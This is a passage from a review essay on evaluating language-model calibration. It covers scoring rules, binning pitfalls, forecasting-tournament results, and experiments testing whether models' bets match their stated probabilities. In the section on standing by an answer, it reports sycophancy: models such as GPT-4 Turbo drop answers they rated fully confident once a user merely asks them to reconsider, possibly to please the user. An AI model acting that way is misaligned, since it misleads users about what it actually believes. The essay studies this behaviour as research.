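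Real forecasts can be informative and still score badly. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) examined rain forecasts for 86 days in Niamey, Niger. A leading European system, which runs a weather model 52 times and counts how many runs produce rain, had a Brier score of 0.266. That was worse than giving the overall frequency of rain every day (0.244) or using a forecast based on past climate records (0.234). Yet the European system separated wet days from dry ones better than the climate-based forecast did, and after recalibration it would have scored 0.200, compared with 0.212 for the climate-based forecast. The researchers fitted the recalibration to the same 86 days, which makes both recalibrated scores look better than they would on new data.

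A few large errors can also outweigh many good forecasts. In *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, Siegert (2013) constructed a forecaster who gives the right probability in five cases out of six but says 100% in the sixth, where the right probability is 55%. The miscalibration is 0.034 and the resolution is 0.029, so someone who always stated the average frequency of 30% would get a slightly better Brier score.

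The uncertainty term makes it misleading to compare Brier scores from different sets of questions. If 90% of the answers were "yes", a forecaster who always said 90% would score 0.09, the same as B scored on balanced questions. Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing scores directly only when they come from exactly the same questions. One alternative is a skill score, which gives the share of a reference forecast's error that the forecaster removes. With A as the reference, B's skill score is 64% and C's is 48%. Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, but for the Brier score the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

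### Telling true claims from false ones

AUROC measures discrimination alone. If s⁺ is the probability given to a randomly chosen true claim and s⁻ the probability given to a randomly chosen false one, then

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

For B, the true claim has the higher probability in 81% of pairs and the two are tied in 18%, so the AUROC is 0.90. C has the same AUROC because moving 90% to 70% and 10% to 30% doesn't change the order. A scores 0.50, which is chance level.

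| Forecaster | ECE | Brier | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| B: 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| C: 70% or 30% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

AUROC depends on which claim the researcher scores. Most language-model studies score the model's confidence in its own answer. B answers "yes" or "no", always with 90% confidence, so its AUROC is 0.50 because a constant confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. B's Brier score is 0.09 whichever claim is scored. A model can therefore forecast events very well and still have a confidence AUROC no better than chance.

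### Shading and sincere doubt get the same score

C's ECE of 0.20 shows that the stated probabilities don't match the frequencies, but not why. If Forecaster D saw the same evidence as C but really was only 70% sure each time, D would state the same probabilities on the same questions. D would then get the same scores as C, even though D is underconfident and C is shading.

These formulas take only the stated probabilities and the outcomes as inputs, so no refinement of them could distinguish C from D. Their bets could, because when both say 70%, C should pay up to 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the answer is "yes", whereas D should pay at most 70 cents. Recalibration would correct both sets of forecasts equally well, so a user who only wants accurate probabilities may not care which forecaster produced them.

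### Bins and small samples

The formula for ECE doesn't specify the bins, so researchers have to choose them. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that using 9, 10 or 11 bins for one set of forecasts in the Niamey data produced very different reliability diagrams.

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model assigns 91% confidence to one group of answers and gets 99% of them right, and assigns 99% confidence to an equally large group and gets 91% right. If both groups fall in the same bin, the errors cancel and the gap between average confidence and accuracy is zero. Language models' stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale, so most answers may end up in one or two bins.

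Narrower bins contain fewer answers, so chance produces larger gaps between the stated probability and the share of answers that are right. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers a probability of 70%, the share that are right will differ from 70% by 11 percentage points on average. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so gaps caused by chance add up instead of cancelling. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins that gives the least biased estimate grows with the sample size.

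*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured how sample size affects ECE by drawing 100 subsets of each size from 771 sentences in a test of gender bias. The average ECE of a DeepSeek model was 0.263 with 50 sentences and 0.240 with 500. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, partly because subsets of 500 drawn from 771 sentences overlap heavily. Small samples would inflate ECE proportionally more for a well-calibrated model, since more of its measured error would be due to chance.

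One correction, from *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), reduces the bias in the squared error, so that using ten times as many bins requires only about three times as many answers instead of ten. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adds bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) shows that its estimate of the average gap is unbiased if it correctly classifies each probability as too high or too low, even if the size of the error is wrong.

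Dimitriadis and colleagues let the data, rather than the researcher, determine the bins. They sort the forecasts and merge neighbouring groups whenever the group with the higher forecasts has a smaller share of true claims. If 8 of 10 claims given 60% were true but only 6 of 10 given 70%, the method pools them into one group in which 14 of 20 were true. This assumes that claims given higher forecasts are at least as likely to be true as those given lower ones, which is usually reasonable.

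But *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) finds that, under the usual assumptions, the bias from binning shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as many questions.

Papers still compute ECE differently. *InteractComp* (2025), a test of search agents, uses 5 bins, *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses 10, and *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses 20. The first two also exclude answers without a valid confidence, which could make a model look better calibrated if it tends to produce malformed answers on hard questions. The difference between an ECE of 0.08 in one paper and 0.12 in another may therefore come from the method rather than the models. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) does better by reporting several estimators,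 including one that uses smoothing instead of bins and comes with a 95% interval.

### When the questions mislead

A model can be well calibrated on a whole set of questions while making opposite errors on different parts of it. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 80%, and is right on 95% of medical questions and 65% of legal ones. With equal numbers of each, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, yet it is underconfident by 15 points in medicine and overconfident by 15 in law. A lawyer who saw only the ECE would not know about the overconfidence. The Brier score does reflect these errors, since it would improve from 0.160 to 0.138 if the model stated 95% for medical questions and 65% for legal ones. But researchers have to score each subject separately to find where the errors are.

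Matta and colleagues also look at just the questions a model gets wrong, where any confidence above zero is miscalibrated. But any forecaster who sometimes makes mistakes would look miscalibrated on those questions, and nobody could pick them out in advance. Splitting by subject or difficulty is a fairer test because users can tell beforehand which group a question belongs to.

Contaminated questions, whose answers were in the model's training data, can also make calibration look better than it is. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 60 of 100 test questions and gives them with 99% confidence, all correctly. On the other 40, its confidence is 85% but only 60% of its answers are right. Its ECE is about 0.11 on the full test but 0.25 on the new questions. Its AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.50 because its confidence differed only between memorised and new questions. Forecasting questions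 have the same problem if the training data includes the outcomes, so a clean test needs events that took place after the data was collected.

### Claims with no outcome to score

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2035, and some claims can never be scored, such as those about what would have happened if a patient had refused treatment. In both cases, researchers can still check whether a model's probabilities are coherent, but coherence doesn't establish calibration.

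Calibration on rare events is nearly as difficult to measure. Among 100 claims that each have a 1% chance of being true, two or more will turn out true about a quarter of the time. If the chance is 2%, none will turn out true about 13% of the time. A hundred outcomes therefore cannot reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk, though the difference could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to accept the risk.

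Calibration is also hard to measure for long answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that every calibration measure needs a confidence and a judgement of correctness for each answer. A page of legal advice may contain nine sound claims, one false one and a serious omission. Labelling the whole page right or wrong discards most of that information, and researchers have not agreed on an alternative.

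### Should every evaluation report calibration?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that these difficulties don't justify omitting calibration where it can be measured. They reviewed public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but none on calibration. They call the review illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's GPT-4 report included calibration, but later releases didn't.

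They propose that every benchmark result come with a calibration score, that leaderboards add a column for it, and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw in the method. Most benchmarks with multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics or code already judge correctness, so developers would only need to record the model's confidence as well. They also want researchers to say whether that confidence comes from token probabilities, the model's words or its behaviour, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another.

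There is a strong case for reporting some measure of confidence quality, but one of their main examples calls for more than a calibration score. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time, and prefer the one whose confidence identifies the 10% it gets wrong. A model with the same accuracy that assigned 90% confidence to every answer would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't identify any of its errors. If leaderboards ranked models by ECE, developers could rank higher by training models to give their average accuracy as their confidence in every answer. A Brier score would reveal that strategy if it were split into miscalibration and resolution and broken down by subject.

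## How well calibrated are current models?

Developers rarely report calibration scores for recent models, so most current measurements come from outside researchers. When these researchers ask a model how confident it is in its own answers, it is usually overconfident. The best systems now forecast real events as accurately as expert human forecasters, but few forecasting tournaments publish calibration scores.

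### Confidence in the model's own answers

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents from six laboratories on question answering and asked each to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time, so it made about nine times as many mistakes as its confidence implied. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. Almost all of Sol's ratings were between 90 and 100, much like those of the small models tested earlier in 2026, so they did little to help a user identify its wrong answers.

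Overconfidence can be far worse on problems at the edge of a model's ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. The model gave a probability of success for each, then worked on them until 1 September 2026, with web search, computation and several copies of itself running in parallel. Khaitan and colleagues removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, which left 87.

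The model expected to solve about 54 of these and solved 9. Its average stated probability was 61.7%, its success rate was 10.3% and its ECE was 0.513. It was overconfident at every level:

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

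The request may have inflated the lowest probabilities, because it asked for 100 conjectures with at least even odds. A model that could find only 20 would have had to return a short list or overrate the other 80, and nearly half of the conjectures were rated just above the cutoff. The request can't explain the whole error, since the model solved only 6 of the 25 conjectures that it rated between 70% and 89%.

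The probabilities still carried some information. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem had a higher rating than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on only nine successes, five of which came from two families of linked problems. A mathematician could reasonably use the ratings to decide which conjecture to try first, but not whether any was worth trying.

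On other tasks, models' confidence does not even rank correct answers above wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on the narrow task of working out an author's age from their writing. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed widely and reliably between models, so a rating was better evidence of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was correct.

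### KalshiBench and a possible misreading

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built KalshiBench from questions on Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. He gave five models 300 questions that closed after 1 October 2025, too late for the outcomes to be in their training data. Each prompt contained a question and its rules but no news or search results. He told the models to reason, answer "yes" or "no", and then rate their confidence that the answer was "yes" from 0 to 100.

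Nel reports an ECE of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Only Claude had a better Brier score than a constant forecast of 40%, the share of questions that resolved "yes". Claude's largest error was at the top of the scale, where events it gave a probability above 90% happened 70% of the time. Events it gave a probability below 10% happened 19% of the time.

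But the figures for the other models may be misleading. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, yet gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once. It probably took the number to mean its confidence in the answer it had just given, so that "no" followed by 90 meant a 90% chance of "no". The prompt encourages this reading by saying that a model that is 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time. Nel's analysis would have scored that 90 as a 90% chance of "yes".

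| Model | Reported ECE | "No" answers | "Yes" put below 50% | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 228 | 117 | 81.7% | 65.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 | 80.1% | 65.3% |

The average confidence in the table largely avoids this problem, because it counts a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no". By this measure, every model was still overconfident, but by 4 to 16 percentage points rather than up to 40. GPT-5.2's gap was about 15 points and Claude's was between 4 and 5. The calibration error is at least as large as these gaps, since overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. Nel's conclusion that all five models were overconfident therefore seems sound, but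 his ranking of them may partly reflect which ones understood the question as he intended.

### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and software generates the rest from databases of, for example, share prices and armed conflicts. The institute's earlier report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

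By July 2026, several systems had roughly matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Its score was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), and the scores of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were too.

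ForecastBench now reports scores on a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. Tim Harford, in *AI Can Predict the Future. Do We Let It?* (published in Arabic), gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. A forecast from an ordinary chatbot is therefore likely to be less accurate than one from the best specialised systems.

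Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with human performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

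A more serious difficulty for measuring calibration is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on market questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were given, and that none beat it by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests. A model that copied the price would be about as well calibrated as the market, regardless of how well it could forecast on its own.

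Another problem with testing models on questions that have already been resolved is that search results may reveal the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, concludes that such leaks or statistical noise could still explain the results behind claims that models had matched superforecasters. In one case it discusses, a model beat the human crowd only after the researchers recalibrated the model's forecasts but not the crowd's.

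Live tournaments avoid leaks because nobody knows the outcomes yet. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of its ten best bots with ten professional forecasters, scoring each yes-or-no question by

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots' average score relative to the professionals was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, in relative terms. The summer 2026 score is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a separate Metaculus competition that ended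 in September 2026.

These results concern accuracy, which depends on both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster who says 85% and is right 85% of the time has a Brier score of about 0.13. So does Forecaster C from the earlier example, who says 70% and is right 90% of the time. Two systems could tie in a tournament even though only one is well calibrated, and a ranking doesn't show whether a system tended to be overconfident or underconfident. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) therefore reports ECE as well as a Brier-based score.

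Success in tournaments may also not extend to conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the crime rate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. People making decisions often need conditional forecasts.

### Does reasoning first improve calibration?

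Nel argues that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, perhaps because a model that keeps producing arguments for its first guess becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. His main evidence is GPT-5.2's high ECE, but the confusion over "yes" and "no" may have inflated it. He also compared GPT-5.2 with other companies' models rather than with GPT-5.2 reasoning less, and his prompt told all five models to reason.

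Metaculus ran a better-controlled comparison in spring 2026 (*FutureEval Spring Results*). It entered each of eight models in its tournament as two bots, one at a standard setting and one with more reasoning. Metaculus gave every bot a summary of recent news and prompted it to consider how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome might come about, and then state a probability. Each bot usually did this five times, and Metaculus combined the probabilities.

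The version that reasoned more scored higher in all eight pairs, which would happen by chance about one time in 256 if the pairs were independent. They were not fully independent, because all the bots answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 with more reasoning and 4.6 without. GPT-5.2, the model Nel's argument mostly depends on, scored 8.6 with more reasoning and 6.5 without, although the margins of error overlap.

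More reasoning therefore probably improves forecasts when the model has recent news to reason about. The Metaculus result doesn't show that it improves calibration, since the bots could have become better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't while remaining just as overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning did not improve calibration in the 2023 experiments by Tian and colleagues, but those models were much weaker. Metaculus could largely settle whether reasoning improves calibration by calculating the calibration error of both bots in each pair on the tournament's yes-or-no questions.

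### Putting a known probability into words

A well-calibrated probability can still mislead people if a model describes it badly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested description alone by giving nine models the probabilities. Each model saw 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood, a cancer or a good display of the northern lights. It chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The prompt asked for only the chosen words, and the models did not search.

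Most models usually chose the same phrase when given the same numbers again, and GPT-5.4 always did. The study's "calibration score" measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers, with a penalty for leaving phrases unused, so it is closer to a measure of discrimination than of calibration in the usual sense. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood. The next best, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78, and most of the others, nearly all small models, did worse.

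Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also tested calibration more directly by comparing the phrases with the probability ranges that experts assign to them. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, with almost no bias in either direction. Seven other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to make events sound likelier than they were. For likelihood, the word "miscalibrated" in the study's title fits the smaller models much better than GPT-5.4.

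No model scored above 0.40 for describing how certain the prediction was, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", even when told how concentrated the estimates were. But they had little reason to use extreme phrases in this test. For an event with a probability near 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates ranged from about 2 to 7 points, so "completely uncertain" would have been a strange description of any of them. When the researchers scored the phrases against the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

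The scores did not differ systematically between serious subjects, such as cancer, and trivial ones, such as restaurants. This doesn't rule out cautious exaggeration, because a model that described every cancer risk one phrase too strongly would still keep the phrases in the right order, and its score would hardly change.

The models in this study were describing numbers they were given, so their phrases aren't evidence of their own credences. The other studies compare stated probabilities with outcomes, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-5.6 Sol would bet as though its chance of being right were 98% or 82%.

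## Do models bet in line with the probabilities they state?

If GPT-5.6 Sol really is 98% sure of an answer, it should be willing to pay up to 98 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the answer is right. If it would pay no more than 82 cents, it may be less than 98% sure, or it may just be cautious about betting. Researchers have offered models imaginary bets to test whether their stakes and odds fit their beliefs. The bets often don't match the probabilities the models state, but the experiments so far haven't ruled out several possible reasons for the mismatch.

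### How a bet reveals a credence

The oldest method is to ask for fair odds. Someone who thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right should offer odds of 3 to 1 in its favor, since 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%. The other person then chooses which side to take, which gives the bettor a reason to offer honest odds. If the bettor offered even odds, the other person could back the answer, and the bettor would expect to lose 50 cents on every dollar bet.

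A price list avoids the language of odds. The bettor sees a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and says whether to buy it at 10 cents, 20 cents and so on up to 90. Someone who buys at 70 cents but not at 80 has a credence between 70% and 80%. The experimenter then picks one price at random and carries out the bettor's choice at that price. Suppose the random price can be anything from 0 to 1, the credence is p and the bettor buys at any price up to b. The expected gain is

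pb − b²/2 = p²/2 − (b − p)²/2

The expected payoff is highest when the limit b equals p, the probability the model believes. Any other limit lowers the expected payoff by half the squared difference between b and p, so a price list gives the same incentive to report honestly as the Brier score.

The size of a stake can also reveal a credence, if we know the bettor's attitude to risk. A bettor with linear utility cares only about average winnings and stakes everything whenever the price is below the credence, so the stake shows only whether the credence is above the price. A bettor with logarithmic utility values each doubling of wealth equally and stakes more the further the credence is from the price.

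Let q be the price of a ticket that pays 1, and f the share of wealth staked. If the claim is true, wealth is multiplied by 1 + f(1 − q)/q, and if it is false, by 1 − f. The bettor chooses f to maximise

p ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p(1 − q)(1 − f) = (1 − p)(q + f(1 − q)), which simplifies to

f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Under the Kelly criterion, a bettor with credence p who can buy a $1 "yes" contract at price q stakes a fraction f = (p − q)/(1 − q) of their wealth. With a credence of 70% and a price of 50 cents, the stake is 0.2 / 0.5, or 40% of wealth. If the credence is below the price, the bettor backs "no" and stakes (q − p)/q. An observer can infer a Kelly bettor's credence from a "yes" stake using p = q + f(1 − q), so a 10% stake at a price of 50 cents implies a credence of 55%.

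### When caution looks like doubt

That inference fails if the bettor is more cautious than the formula assumes. Someone with a credence of 70% who always stakes a quarter of the recommended amount would also stake 10%, and the observer would wrongly infer 55%. A single stake can't distinguish the cautious bettor from the doubtful one, but their bets at other prices can:

| Price of "yes" | Credence 55%, full stake | Credence 70%, quarter stake |
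|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | 25% on "yes" | 12.5% on "yes" |
| 50 cents | 10% on "yes" | 10% on "yes" |
| 60 cents | 8.3% on "no" | 6.3% on "yes" |

At 60 cents, the two bettors take opposite sides. A cautious bettor stakes less, but caution is no reason to bet on the side with the worse odds, so the direction of a bet is better evidence of a credence than its size.

Even the direction of a bet shows what the bettor believes only if the bettor wants to win, and as Herrmann and Levinstein pointed out, nobody knows whether a model cares about winnings. It may write what a skilled trader would write, in which case the stake, like the stated probability, is just a number the model produced on request.

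Agreement between bets and stated probabilities can also be misleading. If the model's stated 70% is still in the conversation when it bets, the model can calculate its bet from that number, and a perfect match would show only that it can do the arithmetic. A fair test requires separate chats for the probability and the bet.

### Odds and imaginary coins

Models don't always seem to understand the bets they are offered. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked three models 187 yes-or-no questions about causation, such as whether a nurse's mistake caused a patient's death. They then asked for fair odds that the answer was correct, explaining that a person could take either side of the bet. GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 for 55% of its answers. When they used a shorter question that only asked for fair odds, it did so for 81%.

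The odds that GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 gave are poor evidence of what they believed. Even odds on a yes-or-no question imply a 50% chance of being right, but GPT-4o was right about 67% of the time, and when asked to reconsider answers to which it had given even odds, it kept 96% of them. Pawitan and Holmes think it misunderstood the request, possibly because they told it to be brief. It may have taken "fair" odds to mean even odds. GPT-4 Turbo always gave odds of 1:1 or lower, while Mistral Large 2 nearly always gave higher odds, so the models may also have differed in which side of the odds they put first.

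Stakes seem easier for models to use. In Todasco (2025), *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, three models predicted whether six other models would answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition, they only made predictions. In the other, they started with a million fictional coins and bet between 1 and 100,000 of them on each prediction at even odds. After each round of 25 questions, they learned which predictions had been right.

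The models' predictions were more accurate when they bet more. They were right on 74% of bets of up to 1,000 coins, 76% of bets between 1,001 and 10,000, and 89% of bets between 10,001 and 40,000. Of the 170 bets above 40,000 coins, 168 were right, or about 99%. Part of this pattern may come from learning during the game. The average balance grew from 1 million to 6.7 million coins, and accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last, so the models had the most coins to bet when they were also predicting best.

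The stakes rank the predictions sensibly but can't be converted into credences. Under the formula, a 1,000-coin stake from a balance of a million would imply a credence of 50.05%, but 74% of such bets were right. The formula assumes a single bet, whereas these models had to spread their coins over 150 bets in each round. The models also never stated a probability, so the experiment doesn't test whether their stakes matched one.

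It is also unclear whether the coins made the models more accurate. Their predictions were right 81.5% of the time with coins and 79.1% without, but with only nine runs in each condition, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Accuracy improved more over the four rounds with coins (12.0 points) than without (2.9 points), but the runs with coins started about 4 points lower.

### Bets against the crowd

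The most direct comparison of bets with stated probabilities is in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 366 Metaculus questions that opened after the models' training data ended. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

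They measured each model's belief both as a stated probability and as a token probability, read from a one-letter reply of "T" or "F". In a separate prompt, they gave the model $100, showed it a market price for the event and told it to bet to maximise either linear or logarithmic utility.

One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, with "yes" priced at 45.4 cents. Suppose a model with $100 to bet put the chance at 60%. With logarithmic utility, it should stake (0.60 − 0.454) / 0.546 of its money, or about $27, on "yes". If it staked $20 on "no" instead, its bet would be on the wrong side and $47 away from the optimum.

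With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the optimum than if they had never bet, or had bet as though every event had an even chance. Errors in calculating the stake could explain some of this, so Pal and colleagues also checked which side the models bet on. No model backed the side favoured by its measured belief more than 79% of the time under any combination of belief measure and utility. Under many of these combinations, the GPT models backed the other side in most of their bets.

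When Pal and colleagues offered a wager on a fair coin at a price of 25 or 75 cents, the stronger models (GPT-4o and both Gemini models) staked exactly the right amount every time. GPT-4o mini, Mistral and Llama made mistakes about the amount but always chose the right side. Only Gemma sometimes chose the wrong side, so its results on the Metaculus questions may reflect trouble with betting itself.

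### Did the price change the models' minds?

In the coin toss, the price gives no reason to doubt that the chance of heads is 50%. But when the question is about company revenue, a price based on at least 100 forecasters is evidence about the answer, and a sensible bettor might revise its estimate after seeing it. Pal and colleagues measured the models' beliefs without showing the price and did not measure them again afterwards, so they didn't control for such revisions.

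The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the prompt. The main text says the prompt stressed that the market was "fair and arbitrage-free", which would be a strong reason to trust the price. But the prompt printed in the appendix says the market "is inefficient and may not reflect the true odds". That wording gives less reason to defer to the price, though a model could still reasonably assume that the crowd had information the model lacked.

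The simplest kind of deference, in which a model averages its own estimate with the market price, can explain why it bets too little but not why it bets on the opposite side. Suppose the model's estimate is 70%, the price is 50 cents, and it weights the two equally. Its new credence is 60%, so it should stake 20% of its money on "yes" instead of 40%. Giving the price more weight could lower the credence as far as 50% but no further, so the model would still have no reason to bet on "no".

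A model can rationally switch sides after seeing the market price if it treats the crowd's evidence as independent of its own. Suppose the model starts from even odds, its evidence raises the probability to 55%, and "yes" is priced at 70 cents. Going by its own estimate, it should bet "no" at that price. If the crowd's evidence is independent, the combined odds are (0.55/0.45) × (0.70/0.30), or about 2.85 to 1, which is a probability of 74%, so the model should bet "yes". This reasoning can't justify a switch when the model's estimate and the price are on opposite sides of its starting point. The crowd has also probably considered much of what the model knows, which would make its evidence less independent.

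If a model fully accepted the price, neither side would be worth backing, but the prompt required it to bet, so its choice would reveal nothing about its belief. Pal and colleagues report a correlation of around 85–90% between the sides each model chose under the two utilities, so the choices weren't random. Something consistent must have guided them, such as a preference for one side or a new estimate made in the betting chat.

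The model seems quite likely to have formed a new estimate in the betting chat, because the prompt told it to do so before betting and allowed it to reason. The "T" or "F" measure gave it no chance to reason. A model could have leaned towards "T" in a one-letter reply, then reasoned its way to 30% in the betting chat and bet on "no", consistent with its new estimate. Comparing each bet with the estimate made in the same chat would show whether this happened. Another control would be to vary the price at random and tell the models that it was random, so they would have no reason to learn from it.

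The direction test is also sensitive to small changes in stated probabilities that are close to the price. If the price is 45.4 cents, a two-point drop reverses the correct bet for a model that stated 47%, while a model that stated 90% would need a drop of about 45 points. Both cases count equally in the match rate, so a low rate is less worrying if many of the stated probabilities were close to the price.

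Pal and colleagues have shown that the probability a model states in one chat is a poor guide to which side it will bet on in another, where it can see what the crowd thinks. This matters for anyone planning to let a model trade on its forecasts. The experiment doesn't show that the models bet against what they believed when they placed the bets.

They also report that better-calibrated models tended to bet less in line with their token probabilities, with rank correlations of −0.46 for linear utility and −0.25 for logarithmic utility. For stated probabilities, the correlations were positive, at 0.25 and 0.11. With only seven models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.79 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so none of these correlations establishes a relationship.

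### Standing by an answer

Pal and colleagues also tested whether models were more likely to keep answers they were confident in, as people usually are. After a model answered a question, the researchers challenged it with a message such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", whether or not the answer was right. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and the share of its answers that the model kept. A score of 1 means that the share rose with each step up in confidence, even if only slightly.

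Averaged over four question sets, with confidence measured by token probability, the scores were 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small models ranged from 0.76 for Gemma to 0.04 for Llama. Models generally defended their answers more often when they were more confident, so their behaviour matched their confidence better here than in the bets.

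Llama's low score depends heavily on how Pal and colleagues measured its confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it scored −0.89 when they used token probabilities, meaning that it kept its less confident answers more often. It scored 0.64 when they used the agreement among 100 sampled answers. Llama's reactions to the challenges were the same in both cases, so at least one of the two measures must be a poor guide to the confidence behind those reactions.

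Whether a model keeps its answer when challenged is also an imperfect sign of belief, because it may change the answer to please the user. Pawitan and Holmes found that GPT-4 Turbo rated its confidence at 100 out of 100 every time on questions about whether an argument was valid. In separate chats, it changed 88% of its answers when they asked it to "think again carefully".

How often Mistral Large 2 kept its answers depended heavily on the wording of the request. On the causation questions, it kept only 13% of them after the plain request to think again, but 98% when the researchers first asked for its confidence and then explained that they always ask for a double check. It seems to have taken the plain request as a hint that the answer was wrong, since its confidence in its answers is unlikely to have changed that much.

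Pal and colleagues also found that telling Llama to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about the others raised its average score from 0.59 to 0.75 when they measured confidence by sampling. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from models not taking confidence into account when they respond, even when they have a usable measure of it.

### Beliefs during a game

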